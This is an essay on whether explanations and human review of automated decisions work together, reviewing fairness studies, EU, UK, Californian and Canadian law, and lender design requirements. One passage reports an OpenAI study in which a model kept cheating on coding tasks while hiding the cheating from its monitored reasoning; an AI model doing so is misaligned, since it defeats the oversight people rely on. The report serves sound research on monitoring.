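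Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl gave all 196 participants in *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations* (2022) the same detailed explanation of a loan refusal, and varied only whether a person or an automated system had supposedly made the decision. Participants rated the automated system slightly higher for informational fairness (3.68 out of 5, against 3.47 for the person). Their comments suggest that they liked its apparent lack of emotion. Because everyone received an explanation, the study can't show that explanations caused this preference. The Austrian applicants, however, gave their best ratings to a human who explained.

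Perhaps people assume that a human recruiter had reasons even if she doesn't state them, but want to see a machine's. If so, the effect of explaining a reviewed decision depends on whether people see the decision as human or automated. If applicants see it as the reviewer's, explanations should add less than they would without review, and the two safeguards would be substitutes in their effect on perceived fairness. If applicants see it as the software's, explanations should help about as much with review as without it. Yurrita and colleagues suspect that many of their participants took the second view, because the software always assessed Kim's application first.

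### Which reviewers people trust

Other studies have found that human involvement does raise perceived fairness, at least when the person makes the final decision. Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022), in *Humans versus machines*, surveyed a random sample of 3,930 people from the German population, whereas most research in this area relies on volunteers from online platforms. Each respondent judged one scenario from each of four settings: banking, employment, prisons and unemployment services. Respondents considered an algorithm that advises a human decision-maker fairer than an algorithm that decides alone, and about as fair as a process run mainly by people. They objected to full automation most strongly in decisions about jobs and early release from prison.

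Yurrita and colleagues (2025) asked what people think a human adds to automated decisions. They interviewed 21 people who let their homes to tourists, then ran an experiment with 223 others about a city that uses AI to detect illegal holiday lets. In one version, the AI decided whether to send the owner a warning. In the other, the AI only flagged suspicious addresses, and a civil servant judged the evidence and decided whether to send the warning.

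Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the owner) and integrity (whether it follows acceptable principles). The version with the civil servant scored higher on all three. The difference was largest for ability (eta squared 0.32), followed by integrity (0.24) and benevolence (0.18). But the average benevolence rating was below the midpoint of the −3 to 3 scale in both versions, at −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without.

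The civil servant also raised perceived fairness by 1.25 points on the seven-point scale. According to the researchers, people consider the process fairer because they consider the decision-maker more competent and more principled. Perceived benevolence didn't significantly predict fairness once the researchers accounted for perceived ability and integrity.

That account is plausible, but the figures can't separate the effect of perceived ability from that of perceived integrity. The researchers estimated an effect of 1.40 points through ability and, in a separate analysis, 1.23 points through integrity. Together these are more than twice the total effect, so they must largely overlap. Participants who thought well of the decision-maker probably gave high ratings on everything. Participants also rated the decision-maker just before they rated fairness, which may have made them pay more attention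 to the human's presence than someone opening a warning letter would.

The contrast with Kim's loan has several possible causes. The civil servant decided every case, whereas the bank employee stepped in only when the software's confidence was low, so participants couldn't know whether anyone had looked at Kim's application. Yurrita and colleagues think this difference, along with their new questions about the decision-maker, probably explains the contrast. The setting may matter too, since Kern and colleagues found that people minded full automation less in banking than in employment or criminal justice. If the first explanation is right, a lender that reviews only flagged cases probably won't get much credit from applicants for those reviews.

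Neither study varied explanations, so neither can show whether people value a reviewer more when they also get reasons. The holiday-let interviews suggest owners want both a reviewer and reasons. Of the 21 owners, 20 judged the decision-maker's integrity by what it based its decisions on, and many wanted to know exactly which rule they had broken. But participants in the experiment didn't rate integrity significantly higher when the AI checked fixed conditions than when it calculated a probability.

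### Getting the result one wanted

Kim's loan is always refused, which keeps the outcome from skewing the comparison but also hides its effect, which may matter most to a real applicant. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, had 929 people in Germany take part in what looked like a live test of an AI system. The system supposedly distributed work tasks, working hours, allotment gardens and kindergarten places among participants. Each person entered their preferences and got what they wanted in two of the four rounds, chosen at random. Before hearing the result, they saw either no explanation of the system, a short list of the factors it considered, or a long technical description with a diagram of a neural network.

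A favourable result raised every rating, including how fair people thought the procedure was, even though winners and losers went through the same procedure. It was the strongest single predictor of perceived fairness. The researchers found no effect of transparency on average. They had expected the short explanation to help people who had lost out, but found no sign that it did.

The study is decent evidence that transparency had no large effect on average, since it had about 310 people at each level of transparency, enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. The reported Bayes factors are close to zero, which makes the evidence against an effect look stronger than it is. They are that low partly because the researchers used the default settings of the statistical program brms, which put no limit on how large an effect might be and so favour zero almost automatically.

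This doesn't contradict the strong effect of explanations in Kim's case. Esch and colleagues asked about the fairness of the procedure and of the outcome, while explanations in Kim's case clearly improved a third measure, the information received. The explanations in Esch and colleagues' study also described the system in general, without showing participants what would have changed their own results. Outcomes may also matter less to onlookers. In *Who Made That Decision and Why?*, participants judged a recommendation about someone else. A favourable recommendation raised the AI's perceived fairness by 0.37 on the regression's scale, slightly less than the 0.45 for the two best explanations.

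Because outcomes strongly affect people's judgments, experiments with a fixed refusal probably understate the value of human review. Review can please applicants by changing their results, but participants who read about Kim never see that happen. The effect of outcomes can also make the two safeguards complements. The invented lender's reviewers reverse 110 wrongful rejections without explanations and 134 with them. The 24 extra applicants would presumably think better of the lender, even if only the reviewer saw the explanation.

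### Why ratings can rise while the group gap doesn't fall

Kim's case shows that perceived fairness can improve without any change in decisions. Every participant judged the same refusal, and those who read an explanation rated the information as much fairer. Applicants also can't tell from their own letters whether there is a gap between groups, and some participants assumed that software can't be biased.

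Because people rate favourable results as fairer, the average rating can rise even as the gap in approval rates between groups widens. Suppose the lender approves 100 of 200 applicants in group A and 75 of 200 in group B, and that approved applicants rate its fairness at 5 out of 7 and refused ones at 3. The average rating is 3.88. If the lender approves 20 more people in group A and no more in group B, the average rises to 3.98, while the gap grows from 12.5 to 22.5 percentage points. Esch and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave good ratings even to a process known to be biased if it had favoured them.

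Telling people about unfairness between groups may not change their ratings much either. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), researchers told some participants that hiring decisions are unjust to marginalised groups. This lowered ratings of procedural fairness by 0.29 points, a small effect (partial eta squared = 0.01), and did not detectably change ratings of outcomes, personal treatment or fairness in general. Participants already considered hiring unfair on average, so many of them may have learned nothing new from the statement.

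Ratings can also move in the wrong direction. If a lender hired reviewers who narrowed the gap, some applicants might trust it less, since oversight slightly lowered people's belief that Kim's bank was consistent and unbiased. Even if two models disadvantage women equally, an explanation that mentions gender will probably alarm people more than one that mentions a proxy for it, as it did the reviewers in Goyal and colleagues' experiment.

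Yurrita and colleagues recommend aiming for "appropriate fairness perceptions", meaning that people rate a system highly when it is fair. To test this, researchers would have to vary the system's actual fairness along with the safeguards. Suppose that without explanations, applicants rate both a fair lender and a biased one 4 out of 7. If explanations raise both ratings to 5, applicants are more satisfied but no better at telling the lenders apart. If explanations instead raise the fair lender's rating to 5 and lower the biased one's to 3, applicants are better able to tell which lender to complain about, even though the average rating is still 4.

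## What does the law require of the two together?

Legislators seldom describe safeguards as complements or substitutes, but they often write rules that imply one or the other. Some laws require an organisation both to explain automated decisions and to let people review them. Others let it offer one safeguard in place of another, or exempt it from explaining once a person takes part in the decision. Under an exemption of this kind, a bank that adds a reviewer may have to tell applicants less than before.

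### The EU's AI Act

The main duties in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that score creditworthiness, select job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. The Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

*Article 13*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Under the Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence,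 training and authority".

These articles require both safeguards and treat information as something reviewers need, but the requirements are limited. A reviewer might be able to interpret a score without a breakdown of it, and Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account. Article 14 also requires that someone be able to override the system, but generally not that someone review every case. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law can waive this for policing and border control.

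But Article 14 also contains a hint that explanations and human review are partly substitutes. Oversight should reduce risks "in particular where such risks persist" after providers have met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that those include transparency. If reviewers handle the risks that remain after transparency, better transparency leaves them less to do.

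Article 86 gives the person affected a separate right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers significant decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems, even when a person makes the final decision. But Article 86 doesn't entitle her to have anyone reconsider the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which is hard if nobody has to consider the challenge.

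Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, expects this to limit the article's practical effect because EU privacy law covers many of the same decisions.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but days before, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Articles 13, 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

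The amendments did not change Article 86. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that provisions without their own start date still apply from 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation appears to apply already. However, this right covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 before then.

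Older systems may be exempt for much longer. The Act will generally apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One sale before that date is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. A bank could therefore install a scoring system in 2029 and have no duties under these articles, if the developer first sold it in 2027 and hasn't significantly changed its design since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

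### The GDPR and two court cases

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

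The GDPR therefore requires explanation and review together, but it ties both to "solely" automated decisions. Article 15 requires explanations "at least" for those decisions, which leaves some room for explanations of others, but an applicant can rely on it with confidence only if no person was involved.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered a German credit agency that had scored a person whom a lender then refused a loan. The agency disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret, arguing that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe no explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because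 it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

The judgment closes that gap but leaves open how strongly a lender must rely on a score to meet the test. A lender that refuses everyone below a threshold clearly meets it. A lender whose underwriter weighs the score against payslips and a phone call may not, and in that case it is not clear that either the agency or the lender has to explain the score.

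In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that Article 15 entitles people to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

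In that case, the Court treated explanations and review as complements. It said that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can properly use their right to contest it. This is plausible for appeals, where the applicant has to supply the argument, although the Court had no data on how often people win with and without an explanation.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers the right to request human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if an underwriter made the decision. The directive defines human intervention as including a clear explanation, a chance to respond and a review, so a lender it covers can't comply by offering only an explanation or only a review.

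### Britain, California and Canada

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have had more freedom to make solely automated decisions, except with sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if it involved "no meaningful human involvement", and an organisation judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can define the phrase further by regulation. Under the ICO's draft guidance, offering an appeal alone does not amount to meaningful human involvement.

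California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement more precisely, in rules that businesses already using such systems must follow by 1 January 2027. An employer that uses software to score job applicants has human involvement only if a person knows how to interpret and use the score, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision. Otherwise, the employer must notify applicants before using the software, explain on request how it reached its result, and generally let them opt out. The employer doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets applicants appeal to a qualified human reviewer.

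California thus lets human review replace other protections in two ways. An appeal can replace the opt-out, but the duty to explain remains. Having a qualified reviewer take part in the original decision removes all of these duties. An employer may need to explain the score to the reviewer for that person to qualify, but once the reviewer qualifies, these rules don't require the employer to explain anything to the applicant.

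Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal agencies, requires both a human decision-maker and individual explanations where a mistake would do the most harm. It covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them, so an agency can't avoid the directive by adding a reviewer. The agency first completes a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. At the lowest level, the system can decide without direct human involvement, and a general explanation of common results is enough. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision, and the agency must explain each refusal to the person concerned.

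### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

These rules differ most in what happens when a person takes a meaningful part in the original decision.

| Rules | What the decision subject can normally get | If a person takes a meaningful part |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation | Still applies |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Explanation and review | No clear right to either |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Explanation and review | Still applies |
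| UK Act of 2025 | Information and review | These safeguards fall away |
| California | Explanation, with an opt-out or an appeal | These duties fall away |
| Canada | Explanation and, at high impact levels, a human decision | Still applies |

Where human involvement removes the duties to explain and review a decision, organisations have a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 people a year, and one in twenty would ask for an explanation and a new review. If each request takes an hour, the lender needs 500 hours of staff time. A clerk who spends 30 seconds confirming each refusal needs about 83 hours. If the regulator accepts the clerk as human involvement, the lender saves about 417 hours, while its applicants lose the right to an explanation and a proper review and get nothing useful from the clerk.

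European data protection authorities addressed this loophole in 2018. They said that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The clerk's involvement doesn't meet that test. But regulators have to find out about it before they can act, and they often rely on complaints. An applicant who is told only that a member of staff made the decision has no explanation that might lead her to doubt it.

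Even genuine human review is a poor reason to drop explanations. If an underwriter carefully considers a score and refuses the loan, the applicant still needs to know if a stranger's debt counted against her. American credit law handles this better because it requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal whether a person or a machine made the decision, but it gives applicants no general right to human review.

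### Green's objection to relying on reviewers

A tougher test of meaningful review helps only if people can do what the law requires. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that they mostly can't. Green examined 41 policies on such oversight, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

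Green objects to the first group because of the loophole just described and because it puts the burden on people to request a review after the harm is done. The second group rests on the assumption that officials will use their discretion well. But police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

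None of the seven policies in the third group defines "meaningful" precisely. They suggest that reviewers should understand the system, have authority to disagree with it, and consider all relevant information. Green replies that many officials already have this authority and use it badly, that explanations don't help people find errors and can increase misplaced trust, and that automation bias persists despite training.

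Some guidance treats frequent agreement with a system as a sign that review isn't meaningful. That is a bad measure, because the reviewer in the earlier example overrode 13 of 100 recommendations and still left more errors than the software alone would have. Green adds that if officials trust a system only when people override it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

Green's second objection is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score must not change any sentences, there is no reason to use it. Oversight rules can also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong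 man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The evidence since 2022 mostly supports Green's doubts about reviewers' ability to detect errors, but the claim that explanations tend to hinder reviewers looks too strong. Haag's later analysis found that explanations had a very small average benefit. Reviewers also sometimes do well. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County corrected many of their tool's errors. The survey shows that lawmakers rarely checked whether review would work, but that doesn't mean review never works.

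### How oversight is supposed to produce fairness

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) are more hopeful in *Better together?*, a legal analysis of the AI Act (unrelated to the child-protection experiment with the same main title). They identify three ways oversight could make decisions fairer. Reviewers could correct bias, and they could provide accountability, since the law can hold people and companies liable but not software. They could also show empathy by noticing circumstances the system doesn't consider, such as a bereavement behind an employee's missed deadlines.

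Explanations probably matter differently for each purpose of human review. To correct bias, a reviewer needs to know what drove the output, or at least where the system tends to go wrong. For accountability, a record of the reasons helps show who made the mistake. Empathy depends mainly on facts outside the model, and an explanation might distract from them, since people tend to give more weight to the factors an algorithm highlights. For example, an explanation that helps a reviewer spot a wrongly recorded debt could make her less likely to ask why the applicant fell behind on a real one.

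Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly supports these aims. Providers choose most of the oversight measures but may know little about where a deployer will use the system, and the Act doesn't require the two to cooperate on those measures before first use. The Act focuses on technical tools and contains little on how organisations should arrange the work. It also doesn't guarantee reviewers enough time or address the risk that explanations will increase overreliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also questions the requirement that providers enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, because much of that bias comes from the design and context of the work and a duty about awareness is hard to enforce.

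The 2026 amendments weakened a requirement that Corrêa and colleagues had relied on. The Act originally required organisations to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Organisations must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to assign oversight to competent, trained people once Article 26 applies.

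The accountability argument is the hardest to reconcile with Green's. A named reviewer gives a victim someone to hold responsible, but that may be the wrong person, as the Detroit case shows. Corrêa and colleagues share this worry and call the reviewer the weakest link. They think the deployer should define and test the oversight tasks before assigning them, which would make it harder to blame a reviewer for failing at an impossible job.

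### Requiring proof that review works

The best reply to Green is that the law could require evidence that human oversight works, and Green proposes much the same. Under Green's proposal, a government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that people can oversee it. Researchers would usually test members of the public first, then the officials who will do the work. The public or an elected body would review the evidence before the agency could use the system, and the agency would keep monitoring it afterwards. None of the 41 policies required such tests of people and algorithms working together.

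A basic test needn't be expensive. Suppose a regulator has a lender add 400 test files to its reviewers' normal work, half with a wrong recommendation and half with a correct one. The reviewers correct 50 of the 200 wrong recommendations (25%) and override 20 of the 200 correct ones (10%). If the decisions are independent, the 95% confidence intervals for these rates are roughly 19% to 31% and 6% to 14%.

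The regulator also needs to know how often the system is wrong. These reviewers correct and override at the same rates as the reviewer in the earlier example, who made things worse when 20 of 100 recommendations were wrong. If 40 were wrong, they would prevent 10 errors and add 6, so review would help. Review prevents as many errors as it adds when the system is wrong about 29% of the time. A software update that makes the system more accurate can therefore make useful review harmful, even if the reviewers work as before, so a certificate issued before the update would be out of date.

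Running the test with and without explanations would show whether they help reviewers, but none of the laws above clearly requires anyone to find out. Effects on group fairness are harder to prove. Under the earlier assumptions, detecting a 5-point change in the gap between groups takes about 12,500 reviewed decisions, and a small lender may not have that many. A provider could pool results from many customers, but this would hide differences between workplaces. Organisations also need to know which group people belong to. The 2026 amendments now allow deployers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, but don't oblige them to look for those biases.

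Test files have their own limits. A falsified debt is easier to plant than an unfamiliar proxy feature, so a lender could pass by catching only the simplest mistakes. Reviewers who know about the test may also be more careful than usual. Accuracy isn't the only reason to require review, either. If a legislature wants a person to hear a defendant or benefit claimant as a matter of respect, a failed accuracy test is a reason to change the system or the reviewer's job, but not a good reason to abolish the hearing.

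## How should a system combine the two?

A lender that wants to combine explanations with human review has to decide what each explanation contains, who reads it and what that person can do about it. Research papers often omit these details. Deck and colleagues examined 175 articles on explainable AI and fairness and found that many were vague about how explanations would make decisions fairer. They ask anyone who claims that explanations improve fairness to specify the kind of explanation, the kind of fairness, how the explanation would improve it, and who benefits. Design requirements need the same detail, including the failure each one should prevent. Few of these requirements have direct support from experiments at real lenders, so a lender should treat most of them as proposals to test.

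### Explanations that reviewers can check

An underwriter can do little with an explanation like "Repayment history −30" unless she can see which records produced it. Without them, she will probably either accept the figure or ignore it. Her screen should therefore show the record behind each factor that strongly affected the score, with its source and date. For an unpaid debt, it should also show the name and address on the account and give her a quick way to ask the credit agency whether the account belongs to the applicant.

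The evidence has to be independent of the score. If the screen backs up a low score with another score calculated from the same credit file, both scores will reflect the stranger's debt.

This requirement has moderate support. It fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, and in a few studies people followed wrong advice less often when researchers had made the answer easy to check. But explanations did little to protect clinicians from biased models, even when the highlighted features were irrelevant to the diagnosis. A lender therefore can't assume that reviewers will check everything they could.

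### Group statistics and proxy warnings

A single application can't show that a lender refuses too many applicants from group B who would have repaid, so reviewers also need each group's error rates, with margins of error, and warnings about factors that act as proxies. A warning such as "People who moved recently repay more often than this weight implies" is most useful next to the factor it concerns.

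There is good evidence that explanations can't replace group statistics. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested 16 variants of explanation methods on software that detects hate speech. The best methods were good at flagging individual biased predictions, but explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. A lender choosing between two models should therefore compare their error rates in each group.

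The case for proxy warnings is weaker. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, it was unclear whether information about the proxy helped people more when they also had explanations. A lender that can remove the proxy's effect from the model should do that first.

### Accuracy in each group

An explanation method can work well on average but poorly for one group. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2020 study of healthcare predictions that tested SHAP and LIME, another method for estimating factor weights. For minority patients, the explanations reflected the model less accurately and changed more between similar cases. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) warns that similar gaps between men and women could lead people to rely on incorrect outputs.

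To test for this, a lender could take 500 applications from each group. If repayment history lowered an applicant's score by 30 points according to the explanation, the lender replaces her history with an average one and checks whether her score rises by 30. Suppose the explanations are off by 3 points on average in group A and by 12 in group B. Reviewers then have worse information about group B, and explanations might widen the gap between the groups. In a model whose factors interact, the explained and measured changes won't match exactly even when the explanation is sound, so the comparison between groups matters more than either average.

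Measuring how closely explanations match people's own reasons can't replace this test, because an explanation can match a person's reasoning and still misdescribe the model's. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses this kind of measure and reports a training method that made the match more equal across groups.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a measure designed for written rationales. The researchers ask a language model to justify its decision and then to justify the opposite decision in the same case. They convert both texts into lists of numbers and calculate

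score = 1 − cosine similarity of the two texts.

A score near zero is a bad sign, because it means that the model's explanations are much the same whatever it decides. A high score is less informative, because a model that can produce convincing explanations for either decision will also get one.

### Plots that hide discrimination

Auditors and company boards often rely on plots that summarise a whole model, but a developer can make these plots misleading. In the Wharton article on transparency, Huang and Hooker explain how this works for partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one factor. To plot the effect of age, the software gives every customer the same age, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other ages.

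Suppose an insurer has 100 customers. Twenty are 20-year-olds with two years of driving experience, who pay £900 each, and 80 are 50-year-olds with 30 years of experience, who pay £500 each. To plot the average price at age 20, the software sets everyone's age to 20, which creates 80 impossible customers who are 20 and have driven for 30 years. If the developer sets the model's price for these customers to £400, the average at age 20 is (20 × £900 + 80 × £400)/100 = £500. If the model's price is also £500 for everyone whose age is set to 50, the plot is flat, although real young customers still pay £400 more than older ones.

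In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) used real data on car insurance claims and criminal defendants to show that a model's discriminatory behaviour can be hidden from explanatory plots while almost all of its original predictions stay the same. This is strong evidence that manipulation is possible, though it doesn't show how often companies do it. Huang and Hooker add that the plots can mislead people even when nobody intends it.

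Their most direct remedy is to compare the model's actual outputs for real groups of customers. They also recommend using several explanation methods and having staff who understand the methods well enough to challenge them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites evidence that SHAP values, like these plots, can understate a model's reliance on a protected characteristic.

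### Rationales written by language models

A language model can learn to leave something out of its rationale without changing what it does. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed that it was cheating on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer revealed it in its reasoning.

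A lender might cause a similar problem by penalising a model whenever its rationale mentions an applicant's postcode. The model could stop mentioning postcodes but keep using them. The lender should instead test the decisions, for example by changing only the postcode and checking whether the result changes. This advice rests partly on an analogy, because OpenAI's model was writing code, not assessing loans. But Wang and colleagues found that rationales written by language models were less reliable than factor weights for detecting bias, so a reviewer shouldn't treat a rationale as proof of how the system decided.

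### Time, authority, training and feedback

A reviewer can understand an explanation and still be unable to act on it. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied this in German consumer lending in *Crediting Humans*. They held a discussion with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The lenders' software shows a green light for approval, red for refusal and yellow when it can't decide. A yellow light sends the case to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and can decide largely independently of the software.

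Staff can also bypass the software when a case doesn't fit its categories. One adviser described a couple in which the man had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the payment easily covered the time until then, but the software registered only that he had no income. Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and want lenders to allow for it.

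The same authority can make decisions worse. Another interviewee described colleagues who turned down a customer because a different customer in the same industry had once defaulted. Reviewers should therefore have written authority to depart from the recommendation, but they should be required to record a reason that someone else can check.

Incentives also matter. An analyst whose bonus depends on how much she lends may take more risks than one whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts. If her employer punishes her for a failed override but not for following bad advice, she has good reason to follow the advice. Training should cover how the system works, since some staff overestimated what it could do and called simple rule-based software "AI". Züger and colleagues suggest appointing someone to oversee the whole process and explain it to everyone involved.

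These interviews show what experienced people think matters, but not how much each change would improve decisions. The evidence on feedback is suggestive, although no study in the largest analysis assigned feedback at random. A lender could tell each reviewer every month which of the loans she approved are in arrears. It seldom learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it could have a second reviewer reassess a random sample of refusals without seeing the first decision.

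Reviewers also need enough time, and reading explanations takes some of it. If reading one lengthens a review from six minutes to seven, the same staff can review only six-sevenths as many cases. The lender would then prevent more errors by reviewing more cases without explanations, unless explanations increase the number of errors prevented per case by more than a sixth.

### Whether to judge before seeing the advice

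An underwriter who sees the score first may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. To avoid this, a lender could have her record a provisional decision before seeing the score and explanation. The lender would then also learn how often the advice changes her mind, and whether the change is usually for the better. But she would have to consider many cases twice.

A study of recruitment suggests that seeing the advice first can sometimes lead to fairer results. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Software recommended 100 candidates for each vacancy, and recruiters could look at them first or start with their own search. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and gender. Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men, so a ratio of 1 means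 equal rates.

| | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations, with no recruiter | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at them and then searched | 0.85 |

The ratio was highest, at 0.88, among candidates whom recruiters found in their own searches after looking at the recommendations. But recruiters chose when to look, often according to the difficulty or industry of the job, so differences between the vacancies may explain the result. The ratio also doesn't account for qualifications. And a recruiter who dislikes a list can search for more people, whereas an underwriter has to judge the applicant she is given. The study gives each lender a reason to test the order before making it a rule.

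### Choosing which cases to review

If a lender reviews only cases in which the model is uncertain, it misses applicants for whom the model's confident predictions are wrong because of a proxy. The lender can also select cases by fairness risk, for instance by reviewing refusals that would become approvals if the applicant had an average length of residence. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that similarly audits individual decisions and works alongside an employer's existing software.

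Suppose the invented lender with 2,000 qualified applicants in each group can review 1,000 refusals, and its reviewers approve a quarter of the wrongly refused applicants they see.

| Cases reviewed | Wrongly refused people among them | Restored | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 6.0 points |
| Those nearest the threshold | 120 in A, 80 in B | 50 | 6.5 points |
| Those that depend on the proxy | 40 in A, 120 in B | 40 | 5.0 points |

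Reviewing the cases nearest the threshold helps more people but widens the gap, because most of them are in group A. Selecting by the proxy helps ten fewer people but narrows the gap. A lender could divide its reviews between the two methods. It should also review some refusals chosen at random, because otherwise it can't tell what both methods miss.

This requirement follows from how the errors arise, but it has no direct experimental support. It also depends on someone having identified the proxy. Selecting cases by group membership would avoid that problem, but the lender would need legal advice because it would be treating applicants differently based on a protected characteristic.

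### Corrections that retrain the model

A reviewer's correction helps the applicant whose case she reviews, and it can also help later applicants whom nobody reviews if the lender uses it to improve the model. *FairCaipi* (Heidrich, Slany and colleagues, 2023) presents a procedure for this and tests it on 1,000 German credit records, in which 72% of men and 65% of women were good risks.

They trained a model on 550 records, kept 150 for corrections and used 300 for testing. Each round has five steps:

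1. The software picks the remaining record about which the model is least certain.
2. The user checks the prediction. If it is wrong, the user corrects it, and the record joins the training data.
3. If the prediction is right, the user sees a SHAP explanation and checks whether gender counted in the biased direction, meaning that being female counted towards "bad risk" or being male towards "good risk".
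4. If it did, the software adds both the record and a copy with the opposite gender and the same outcome. If it didn't, the software adds only the record.
5. The software retrains the model and shows the user how several fairness measures have changed.

The copies train the model to treat otherwise identical applications the same regardless of gender. Over 100 rounds, the user corrected about 35 predictions and 30 explanations, and left the other 35 records unchanged. Heidrich and colleagues compared the resulting model with an ordinary model and with reweighing, which gives some training records more weight so that good outcomes are equally common in both groups. The first three rows show how many percentage points lower each model's approval rate was for women than for men.

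| | Ordinary model | FairCaipi | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 8.9 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Good risks | 5.1 | 3.0 | 12.4 |
| Bad risks | 26.2 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 76% | 72% |

FairCaipi narrowed every gap without making the model less accurate. The zero gap in overall approval rates for reweighing is hard to believe. If that model approved women much less often than men among both good and bad risks, the overall rates could be equal only if the women tested were implausibly better risks than the men. Perhaps the zero describes the reweighted training data and the other figures describe the test records.

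The improvements are also less certain than they look. A random sample of 300 records would include only about 60 women who were good risks, so narrowing that gap by 2 points amounts to one or two people.

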